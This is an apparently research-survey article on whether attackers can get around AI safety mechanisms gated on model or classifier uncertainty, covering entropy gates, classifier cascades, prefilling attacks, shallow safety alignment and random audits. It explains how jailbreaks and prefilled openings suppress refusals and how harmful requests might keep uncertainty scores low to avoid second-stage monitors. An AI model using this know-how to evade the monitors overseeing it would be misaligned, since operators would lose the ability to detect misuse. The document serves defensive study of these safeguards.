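# Can attackers avoid safety mechanisms that trigger only when a model is uncertain?

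## How an uncertainty-triggered safety mechanism works

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is not reliable on its own, so they add other defenses around the model. Many of these defenses run on every request. Others act only when some measure of uncertainty crosses a threshold. They then refuse the request, change how the model composes its answer, or call a slower and more accurate classifier. An *uncertainty gate* is the rule that decides whether to activate such a defense, and the *second stage* is whatever the gate activates. If the measure does not cross the threshold, the second stage does not run. A harmful request that gets through for this reason is a *confident miss*.

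### Entropy and the gate rule

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where likely next words include "blue", "green" and "clear", but not "refrigerator". The model selects a token, appends it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position.

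Sometimes nearly all the probability sits on one token, and sometimes many tokens share it. *Entropy* puts a number on the spread. For n options with probabilities p₁ to pₙ it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Take a toy vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The favored token contributes about 0.04 bits and each of the others about 0.07, for a total of roughly 0.24 bits. If the four tokens instead have a probability of 0.25 each, every one contributes half a bit and the total is 2 bits, the most that four options allow. A gate set at 1 bit fires on the second distribution and ignores the first. The method in *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) follows this rule, interrupting the model when entropy passes a threshold and starting a slower reasoning procedure. Its purpose is better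 reasoning, but a safety gate can use the same trigger.

The formula doesn't take into account what the tokens mean. The entropy would be 0.24 bits whether the token at 0.97 began a refusal or the next line of a dangerous recipe. A *low-entropy continuation* is an answer in which the model is confident about each next token, whatever its content.

### Four quantities that go by the name of uncertainty

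"Uncertainty" refers to at least four different measurements in writing on these defenses, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Next-token entropy carries some information about harm in models with safety training. *Safety Instincts* (2025) compares the average entropy of safe refusals with that of harmful answers across 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models. Refusals had lower average entropy in every model, by between 0.365 and 0.684, plausibly because safety training makes refusals fluent and leaves harmful answers less practiced. But these are averages, and entropy varied more among the harmful answers, so the models may still have written some of them with confidence.

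Researchers disagree about whether a safety mechanism should trigger when a model is uncertain or when it is confident. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before answering. Entropy was lower before the moments when a model corrected itself toward safety (1.296 on average, against 1.473 for other parts of the reasoning), which suggests the model was more confident then. The difference is not large, with a p-value of 0.032, but it led to a defense that inserts safety reminders when the model is confident.

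The same token probabilities can also be used to estimate harm instead of uncertainty. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a trained estimator that takes the model's output distributions over the first ten steps of an answer and returns the probability that the answer will be unsafe. An entropy threshold is not trained to predict harm, and it uses only the spread of the distribution.

*Perplexity* measures how unlikely a text is under a model's predictions. It is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the text. If every token in a prompt had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; if every token had a probability of one in a hundred, it is 100. Perplexity depends on which tokens appeared, while entropy depends only on the model's distribution beforehand. In the toy example above, the entropy is low, but if the text continues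 with one of the 0.01 tokens, the perplexity at that position is high.

High perplexity is a sign of unusual text, which some automated attacks produce. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists perplexity-based detection among the proposed mitigations for attacks on generative models. However, perplexity is only loosely linked to harm. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) notes that harmless prompts can have high perplexity because they are multilingual, noisy or long, and that newer attacks explicitly aim for fluent text. Someone can also ask a harmful question in plain English, without any unusual text.

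*Attention entropy* is measured inside the model. As a model processes a token, each attention head assigns the earlier tokens weights that sum to one and determine how much each of those tokens contributes to the computation. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the entropy formula to these weights and divides by the logarithm of the number of tokens, so the result runs from 0 (all weight on one token) to 1 (equal weight on all). The toy distributions above score about 0.12 and 1 on this scale. *TERM* then averages the results over heads and positions.

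Attention entropy measures where a model draws its information from, and a model can attend broadly and still be sure of its next word. Dang and colleagues say that absolute attention entropy is not a reliable risk signal, since harmless prompts may naturally produce broad attention and some malicious ones produce concentrated attention. Their defense therefore compares the value during the answer with a baseline from the same prompt. They describe even this corrected signal as a control input, not a label of harmfulness.

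The fourth quantity is a *classifier's closeness to its decision boundary*. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score s between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the request is harmful, and labels everything above 0.5 harmful. The classifier is unsure when s is near 0.5. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) writes this as |s − 0.5| < δ, where δ is a margin the operator chooses. Because the classifier learned from examples labeled by harm, this measure is more directly connected to harm than the other three. The classifier can still be confident and wrong, as when it gives a harmful request a score of 0.03, which is far from the boundary and so counts as very sure.

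How far such scores can be trusted depends on their *calibration*. If they are well calibrated, about nine in ten cases scored at 0.9 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that WildGuard, a language model built to classify unsafe text, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts, while the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 34.9 percentage points. Good accuracy is therefore little evidence that a score's distance from the boundary is a useful trigger, though the gap alone doesn't show whether the scores were overconfident or underconfident.

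### Where the gate sits

A gate can act on the prompt, before the model writes anything. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's system tracks shifts in next-token entropy as the model reads the user's message, and calls LLaMA Guard, a separate safety classifier, only if the resulting score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it treats the prompt as benign.

Other gates act during generation, checking the signal again at each token. Unlike a prompt gate, they can react to the answer itself. TERM is in effect a soft gate of this kind, with no hard switch. It gradually scales down the model's internal updates as attention entropy rises above the baseline, so it still intervenes very little when entropy stays low.

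A gate can also sit between a cheap classifier and an expensive one, an arrangement known as a *cascade*. In *CT0* (2026), a fast classifier scores every request in about 8 milliseconds and passes those with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a slower judge. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a similar two-threshold rule in which the cheap part is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂, the rule is:

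- score at or below τ₁: allow the request
- score between τ₁ and τ₂: ask the expensive classifier
- score at or above τ₂: treat the request as harmful

Some cascades escalate exchanges that look suspicious, rather than those the first classifier is uncertain about. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Every exchange that scores above a single threshold goes to the second classifier, including those the first classifier considers plainly harmful, so the first classifier can't block anything alone, as it can in an uncertainty-triggered design. In both designs, a harmful exchange with a low enough first score never reaches the second classifier, which matters more to an attacker than how high scores are handled. In one version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues set the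 threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of known attack examples, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

The width of the band in an uncertainty cascade involves the same tradeoff. A larger margin δ escalates more cases, which costs more but misses less. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* describes a classifier with its boundary at 0.15. A margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30. With the wider margin, the cheap classifier can no longer clear a request alone, so it can't confidently pass a harmful one. However, most of the saving is lost, because most harmless traffic also scores in that range.

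### Why developers use gates

The most obvious reason for gating is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a second, equally capable language model could double the expense of running the service. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use. Their new cascade refused 0.05% and cost about 40 times less than a single large classifier reading every exchange, though part of that saving came from cheaper classifiers and better engineering rather than gating.

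Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that LLaMA Guard took just over half a second per prompt on a high-end graphics processor, a delay users would notice if it came before every answer. Calculating entropy adds almost no delay because the model already computes the token probabilities.

Another concern is *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. A security engineer asking how an attack works may phrase the question much as an attacker would. A sensitive filter that refuses requests by itself will turn away many such people, but false alarms matter less if the filter only sends requests for a second check. A gate that changes the model's output directly, as TERM does, is likewise meant to leave ordinary answers alone.

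The gate also improves detection in some systems but not in others. *CT0* reports that the cascade caught 94.4% of harmful requests, and that running the slow judge on every request caught more, with a similar rate of false alarms. But the cascade needed the judge for only a third of the requests. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, found that their cascade made fewer errors than either of its parts.

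### Attacks and how researchers test against them

NIST defines a *jailbreak* as an attack by the system's own user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", for instance to get past a refusal. The term covers both hand-written and automatically generated inputs. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful attempts that produce a harmful answer.

*Prefilling* means fixing the first words of a model's answer so that the model continues from them. Some programming interfaces offer this as an ordinary feature. Anthropic's developer reference page *Create a Message* illustrates it with a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun, where the developer supplies the opening "The best answer is (" and the model only has to add the letter. Requests to prefill return an error on models that don't support it. An attacker can use prefilling to start the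 model on an answer that it would otherwise have declined to begin. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate threat model because the attacker must control the start of the answer as well as the prompt. Prefilling matters for gates that act during generation because the attacker supplies the opening words, where a refusal would normally appear.

A *static test* runs a defense against attacks made without regard to it, often a fixed collection from earlier work. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defenses, with success rates above 90% for most of them. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the 12.

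### The question

An attacker avoids the mechanism by getting harmful output while the measured quantity stays on the inactive side of the threshold. The figures that researchers usually publish do not isolate how often both happen in the same attempt. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone makes 100 harmful attempts. The gate fires on 80, and the second stage stops 70 of those. Of the 20 that leave the gate inactive, the model itself refuses 12 and answers 8. Those 8 answers are the confident misses. The attack success rate is 18%, which is too high as a measure of confident misses because it includes ten failures of the second stage. The gate's *recall*, the share of harmful cases that it catches, is 80%, which makes its *false negative rate* 20%. That rate is also too high because it includes the 12 requests that the model refused without help.

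The evasion rate also depends on who chooses the attempts. On a static test, it applies only to a particular collection of prompts. Against an adaptive attacker, it is the highest rate the attacker can reach by searching for inputs that keep the score low. Some designers expect such attempts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that adversaries may try to minimize the entropy shifts their detector relies on. *SafeThinker* (2026), which chooses defenses based on an initial classifier's confidence about risk, acknowledges that an attack rated benign with high confidence could bypass the deeper defense.

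## The theoretical argument: confidence and harm are different quantities

An uncertainty gate measures how sure a model or classifier is, but the defender wants to prevent harm. No measure of uncertainty shows by itself whether a request is harmful. If high uncertainty correlates with harm for a model on certain inputs, that correlation may not hold on others.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that uncertainty estimates have no ground truth. We can check whether a photograph shows a cat, but nothing in the photograph tells us whether an uncertainty of 0.2 is correct. At best, higher uncertainty goes with more errors on average. This allows exceptions, and an attacker only needs to find inputs where the model is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

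A language model's own entropy is even less closely related to harm, because a harmful answer can be correct. A model that fluently and accurately describes a dangerous procedure has predicted its text well.

An attempt is a confident miss only if the request is harmful, the model gives a harmful answer, and the uncertainty score never triggers the safety mechanism.

### The gate limits the recall of the whole system

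For a gated defense to catch an attack, the gate has to fire and the second stage then has to recognize the attack. By the definition of conditional probability,

recall of the system = P(gate fires | attack) × P(second stage catches it | attack, gate fires)

Suppose the second stage catches 95% of the attacks it receives. The system's recall is then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% if the gate fires on 90% of attacks, and 28.5% if the gate fires on 30%.

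| Of 1,000 attacks | Gate fires on 90% | Gate fires on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 855 | 285 |
| Missed by the second stage | 45 | 15 |
| Never reach the second stage | 100 | 700 |

Even a perfect second stage would catch only 900 of every 1,000 attacks with the stronger gate, or 300 with the weaker one. With the weaker gate, raising the second stage's recall from 95% to 99% catches only 12 more attacks per thousand. Any attack in the bottom row that the model answers is a confident miss.

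The 95% has to describe the cases that reach the second stage. Developers more often publish a figure for a whole benchmark, and multiplying by that figure is only safe if the two stages err independently, an assumption that *Agentic Security* (2026) describes as "routinely violated in practice". An uncertainty gate makes the problem worse in one respect, because it passes on the cases that were difficult for the first classifier, and these may be difficult for the second too. If the first classifier can block a request alone, the formula also needs an extra term to count the attacks caught without the second stage.

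Engineers who build image detectors have long accounted for this multiplication. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) gives the example of a 15-stage cascade in which each stage keeps 99.5% of true matches, so the whole cascade keeps about 93%. To limit the loss, the designers set a minimum hit rate for every stage during training. An operator who sets a gate's threshold to stay within a computing budget has no such minimum.

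### When low confidence is a good reason to escalate

Confidence gates work well in many ordinary tasks, and there is a theory of when they should. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for a cascade of two classifiers:

escalate if P(expensive classifier is right) − P(cheap classifier is right) > c

Here c is the penalty for making the extra call. A confidence gate estimates only the first classifier's chance of being right. That is enough if the second classifier is about equally accurate on every case, because escalating then helps most where the first is weakest. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence can be a poor guide when the second classifier does well on only some kinds of input, or when the inputs differ from the training data. Attackers have a strong incentive to produce inputs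 of the latter kind.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows how this can go wrong without any attacker. JEV is a model that picks the better of two answers, and the study examines passing its unsure cases to GPT-6. JEV's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.870 on easy pairs but 0.764 on hard pairs, where the worse answer was written more elaborately. On one kind of prose task it was 0.498, about the 0.5 expected by chance, so no confidence threshold would have helped. The practical loss on the hard pairs was small, since passing cases below 0.9 confidence to GPT-6 would have kept 98.9% of GPT-6's accuracy. A threshold of 0.99 would have matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it would have required passing on 76% of the pairs.

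Some attacks that the first stage confidently misses would succeed even without the gate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the errors a cheap judge shared with other judges were most common among its most confident verdicts. If safety classifiers behave the same way, removing the gate would stop fewer attacks than the formula suggests, because the second stage would also miss many of the attacks that the gate had kept from it.

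### Why past firing rates don't bind an attacker

A firing rate of 90% is an average over a particular collection of attacks. Suppose the collection contains ten styles of attack in equal numbers, and the gate always fires on nine of them and never on the tenth. An attacker who discovers this will use only the tenth. The firing rate then falls from 90% to zero, and the system's recall also falls to zero, although neither the gate nor the second stage has changed.

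*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests on Google's Gemini models in which a perplexity filter was applied to emails containing an attacker's hidden instructions. The filter worked extremely well against an automated attack that produced unreadable text, but poorly against one that produced readable text. A developer who had tested it only against the first attack would have greatly overestimated its recall.

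*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a probe on more realistic data, namely recorded attacks by an automated red-teaming agent that had already got past another set of safeguards. The probe caught most of them, but because the attacks were recorded, the attacker had no chance to respond to the probe.

Two theorems give reason to doubt that a good enough gate could avoid the problem, though neither settles the matter. The first is from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), who prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no prompt filter much faster than the model itself can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to open. A model that computes for long enough can recover a harmful instruction hidden in such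 a puzzle, but a faster filter can't. This is relevant to gates because they are meant to use little compute. But the models in the proof are contrived, and the result depends on a cryptographic assumption. It also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out a gate that uses the model's own activations.

The other theorem, from *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021), shows that being allowed to reject suspicious inputs does not make it much easier to resist attacks that make small changes to an input. The proof starts with a detector that accepts the original input and correctly labels or rejects every input within a distance ε of it. This detector can be turned into a classifier that never needs to reject and withstands changes half as large. If the detector rejects an input at most ε/2 from the original,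 the classifier searches within ε/2 of that input for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is in that range. Any accepted input that the search finds is within ε of the original, so the detector's label for it must be right.

This classifier would be far too slow to use, but it is a good sanity check. Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Jailbreaks often rewrite a whole prompt, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly to language models. It is still a reason to be suspicious of a developer's report that a simple uncertainty threshold stops nearly every attack.

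### The case for the defender

Confident misses can still be hard to produce. The model must comply, the answer must contain useful harmful content, and the uncertainty score must stay low. Suppose that 20% of attempts get the model to comply, 10% of those keep the score low, and half of what remains is useful. Then only 1% of attempts succeed. A defense can be worth having if it makes success this rare, at least until someone finds a method that works repeatedly.

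The requirements may also conflict. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), attacks optimized only to make the model comply tend to produce unlikely text and abnormal activations, which are easy to detect. An attacker who also wants to avoid detection has fewer inputs to choose from.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Both attacks were of a kind that had evaded Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Because one attack reduced accuracy less than the other, the researchers warned that others could probably find methods that do less damage.

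Some attackers also need persistence. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight, and each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours. This is good evidence that requirements add up, but it is weaker evidence for uncertainty gates because these classifiers were trained to detect harm and monitored inputs and outputs in real time. Keeping an entropy score low may be much easier than getting past the classifiers.

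The best argument for entropy gates in particular is that the jailbreak itself may cause the uncertainty. *Safety Instincts* attributes the higher entropy of harmful answers to an "internal conflict" between the refusal the model has learned and the text the jailbreak is meant to produce. If so, an attacker can't easily remove the uncertainty without also removing the jailbreak.

The data behind this account show a tendency, but the entropy distributions for harmful answers and refusals overlap a lot. For each model, the study reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which ranged from 0.303 to 0.569. A single threshold that catches 80% of harmful answers would therefore also fire on at least 23% of refusals in the most favorable model and 50% in the least favorable. Firing on a refusal does little damage, but the overlap means that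 many harmful answers have entropy typical of a refusal. The signal may be weaker still in reasoning models. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* reports an average entropy of 1.451 just before harmful passages of reasoning and 1.482 just before safe ones, a small difference in the opposite direction from what the conflict account predicts.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether some routes to a harmful answer move nearly all the model's probability from refusing to complying. If they do, attackers can suppress the uncertainty signal and still get the answer, which they can't do if every route leaves the probability divided. Such a shift could happen partway through an answer if safety training mainly affects the opening words, as work on shallow safety alignment suggests. The design of the uncertainty measure also matters. Ledda and colleagues describe one image classifier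 where lowering the uncertainty required a notably large change to the input, and another where fooling the classifier also lowered the uncertainty with no extra effort. Settling the question for a given defense would require knowing what share of successful harmful answers stay below its threshold, how far attackers can raise that share by trying, and how much worse the answers become when they do.

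### Random checks on the cases that the gate passes

When a gate wrongly passes a case, the operator gets no sign of the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point about cascades in general: a gate with poorly calibrated confidence can keep cases it should have escalated, "degrading accuracy silently". One remedy is to also send a random sample of the passed cases to the second stage, because an attacker who has learned to keep a score low still can't influence which cases are sampled.

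Suppose the operator checks 5% of passed cases with a second stage that has 95% recall. Each harmful attempt then has a 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% chance of detection. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − 0.0475)²⁰ ≈ 0.62

or about 62%. Over 50 attempts it is about 91%. The same formula appears in the theory of audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given deficient control is 32% in one year and about 69% over three.

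The checks take fairly little extra compute. If the gate already escalates 10% of traffic, checking 5% of the rest raises the share that reaches the second stage to 14.5%. The checks also give the operator an estimate of how much harmful traffic the gate is missing, which the gate alone can't provide. Because nobody has to wait for the result, the operator can use a slower and more accurate classifier. Anthropic cites this as an advantage of its offline monitoring.

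The 62% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but an attacker who has found a working method will tend to reuse it. If the second stage catches only half of the attempts made with that method, the chance of catching at least one in 20 attempts falls to about 40%. If it catches none, random checks won't help, however many the operator runs.

The calculation also assumes that the operator can link the attempts to one person. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) makes a similar assumption for defenses that track users over time, and notes that attackers may rotate accounts. Spreading 20 attempts over 20 accounts doesn't change the chance that at least one is detected, but a ban then removes only one account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) addresses this by combining bans with identity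 checks that make new accounts harder to open. It proposes having a separate team try to get around the identity checks, and adding the time this takes to the estimated effort an attack requires.

However, a single detection shouldn't lead to an automatic ban. If the second stage wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless exchanges, the random checks would produce at least one false alarm for about 5% of innocent users with a thousand passed exchanges each.

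Most importantly, the first detection must come before the harm is done. With a 4.75% chance of detection per attempt, an attacker whose every attempt succeeds gets about 20 harmful answers on average before a check catches one. Random checks are therefore best suited to projects that need prolonged help. Anthropic expects the weapons projects it is most concerned about to take dozens of queries over weeks or months, but acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. An attacker who needs only one answer has a better than 95% chance of getting it without a random check detecting the attempt.

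## Measurements of model confidence during prefilled and jailbroken answers

The longer safety training keeps pushing the model toward a refusal after an answer has begun, the harder it is for an attacker to get harmful text without raising the model's entropy.

### Shallow safety alignment

Safety training seems to act mostly on the opening words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this *shallow safety alignment*. They compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base models, the versions that existed before that training. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and calculated the probabilities that both versions of a model gave at every position in the answer. They then measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

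D(p‖q) = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log₂(pₙ/qₙ)

Here p stands for the trained model's probabilities and q for the base model's. If they match, the divergence is zero. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of starting with a refusal and the trained model has a 95% chance. If we treat refusing and complying as the only two options, the divergence is about 2.9 bits.

Qi and colleagues found that the trained model's predictions diverged from its base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the two models predicted largely the same text.

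Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests and found that every refusal started with the same token. A refusal's opening words strongly affect the rest of the answer. When Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama-2-7B begin its answers with a short apology and refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had no safety training.

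Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to how developers train models. The example answers that people write almost never start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because it scores answers that the model wrote itself, and a model that refuses from the first word rarely writes a harmful opening that could be penalized. Gu and colleagues add that developers usually penalize large departures from the original model to keep it useful, and this penalty favors changing only a few tokens.

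The weakness appears when someone other than the model writes the start of its answer. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they prefilled more of a harmful answer. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) attributed multi-turn attacks to the same weakness, because these attacks lead the model to a point where a compliant opening is the natural continuation.

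The opening of an answer doesn't always determine the rest. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a model began with a disclaimer and then complied anyway. Safety training can also be made to affect more than the opening. Qi and colleagues did this by adding training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a training method for reasoning models after which the divergence stays high throughout the answer on safety data and low on general data.

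### What shallow alignment predicts about entropy

If a trained model and its base model give nearly the same probabilities, they also have nearly the same entropy. Shallow alignment therefore predicts that any conflict between refusing and complying will be strongest near the start of an answer and then fade. It doesn't predict low entropy after that, because a base model's entropy can be very low for the next word in a standard phrase and quite high at the start of a new sentence.

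It helps to separate these two sources of uncertainty. If every possible next token belongs either to a refusal or to a compliant answer, the entropy splits exactly:

H = H(choice) + P(refuse) × H(refusal wording) + P(comply) × H(compliant wording)

The first term measures the conflict. It peaks at 1 bit when the two options are equally likely and falls to about 0.14 bits when refusal has a 2% chance. The other terms measure how many ways there are to word each kind of answer, and they can be large even when there is no conflict.

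This matters for the best evidence in favor of entropy gates, which is the higher entropy of harmful answers in *Safety Instincts*. The difference lasted throughout the answer, and conflict can explain only part of it. The smallest gap among the four models was 0.365. Even if that figure is in bits, the choice term could account for all of it only if the model had about a 7% chance of refusing at a typical token. A sampled answer would then have less than a one in a thousand chance of lasting 100 tokens without turning into a refusal.

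Much of the gap therefore probably comes from wording. Refusals follow a template, while harmful answers, like most useful answers, can be written in many ways. If so, ordinary harmless answers would also have higher entropy than refusals, and an entropy gate would be poor at separating them from harmful ones. *Safety Instincts* compares refusals with harmful answers, so it doesn't test this. If wording explains the gap, a harmful answer with predictable wording could also have low entropy even if the attacker didn't try to lower it.

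### How prefilling defeats refusal

Prefilling is the clearest test of what happens after a compliant opening, because it leaves the request unchanged. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied prefilling mainly in open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short affirmative opening cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

The model's activations still indicated that the requests were harmful, even when it answered them. Kwon trained a probe to detect harm from the activations at the end of the prompt, and it scored the requests the model answered as high as those it refused. The prefilled words come after the prompt, so they can't change those activations, only whether they lead to a refusal.

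To find where refusal fails, Kwon strengthened the activation pattern associated with harm at different points in the response. Strengthening it over the first half brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as over the whole response (41%). Strengthening it over the second half brought back only 6%, even at double strength. This suggests that refusal can still be recovered somewhat beyond the first token or two.

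Kwon also tested whether the prefill works by suppressing safety training or by giving the model a text to continue. Kwon blocked the early part of the response from attending to the prefilled words. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the input. Blocking attention to the prefill in the base model, which has no safety training to suppress, cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. Kwon concludes that the prefill works mostly through language models' ordinary tendency to continue existing text.

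This fits the idea that a prefilled answer involves little lasting conflict, but some pull toward refusal remained. When Kwon cut the link to the prefilled words, the trained model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Prefilling was also somewhat less effective on larger models. A model with 7 billion parameters still refused 24% of requests, and one with 14 billion refused 15%. None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models.

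*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) used the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activations into scores for words in its vocabulary. It tracked words associated with refusal and with harm at each token of the prefill. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal was still detectable.

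Their defense, also called J-Anchor, measures both signals just before the prefilled words and restores the refusal signal whenever it falls too low. The attack success rates below are for StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | Long prefill | Long prefill with J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
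| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |

On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, 11.5% of attacks with a long prefill still succeeded.

J-Anchor acts only on requests for which the harm or refusal signal was strong before the prefill, so its gate doesn't depend on uncertainty. Removing the gate barely changed the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-4B, but it cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 87% to 43%, so the gate's main benefit is to keep J-Anchor from interfering with ordinary requests. Prefilling can't affect the gate, because the signal is measured before the prefilled text appears. The gate isn't protected against attacks that rewrite the request itself, a limitation Kwon notes for prompt-based monitors in general.

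Another approach is to make refusal harder to suppress. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a training method that finds an activation pattern the model relies on to refuse, disables it, and trains the model to refuse without it. Repeating this gives the model several independent ways to refuse. The method reduced the average success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models and several prefill lengths.

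The models varied widely around this average, with three at or below 5.5% and Llama3-8B still between 83.5% and 87.5%. Yet the same trained Llama3-8B had the best result of the five against attacks that change only the prompt, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. Good resistance to ordinary jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a model will recover from a harmful opening.

### The missing measurement

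No published study appears to measure per-token entropy in harmful answers after prefilling. The studies above measure refusal rates, internal signals and differences from a base model. It is therefore an inference that the model is confident about each next token when little remains of the refusal. Researchers have tested at least one confidence-based defense, SafeThinker, against prefilling. A later section covers the results, but a defense's success rate doesn't show how entropy changes along an answer.

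There is also some reason to expect the opposite. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models can implicitly recognize their own text, and that this affects their output entropy. In one experiment, the researchers gave models open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and prefilled the start of an answer about a particular food. The models normally chose a topic before writing their first token, and prefills that disrupted this choice raised the entropy of what they wrote next.

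A model that was about to refuse might likewise become less certain when its answer begins with words it was unlikely to produce. If its uncertainty rose by a large amount and stayed high for many tokens, a gate acting during generation could use that rise. But those earlier requests were harmless, and the disruption concerned the topic of the answer rather than whether to answer. If the refusal signal has faded by the end of a long prefill, as Yang and colleagues observed, the prefilled words would conflict with it less.

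A fairly simple experiment would settle this. Researchers would record the entropy of each token the model writes after a prefill, for harmful requests and for harmless requests with similar openings, and then count the harmful answers whose entropy never crosses a given threshold. They would need the harmless answers to check whether entropy rises after any unfamiliar opening, because the gate would then also trigger for developers who use prefilling legitimately.

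### Entropy while the model reads the prompt

A gate can also measure entropy before the answer begins. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful requests in the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B as the models read a prompt. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces token probabilities. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer's activations, to get rough next-token probabilities at eight layers. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities at each position in the prompt.

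They compared simple summaries, such as the prompt's average entropy, with measures of whether entropy tended to rise or fall along the prompt. One of these trend measures, which they call monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. For each measure, they report the AUROC for ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

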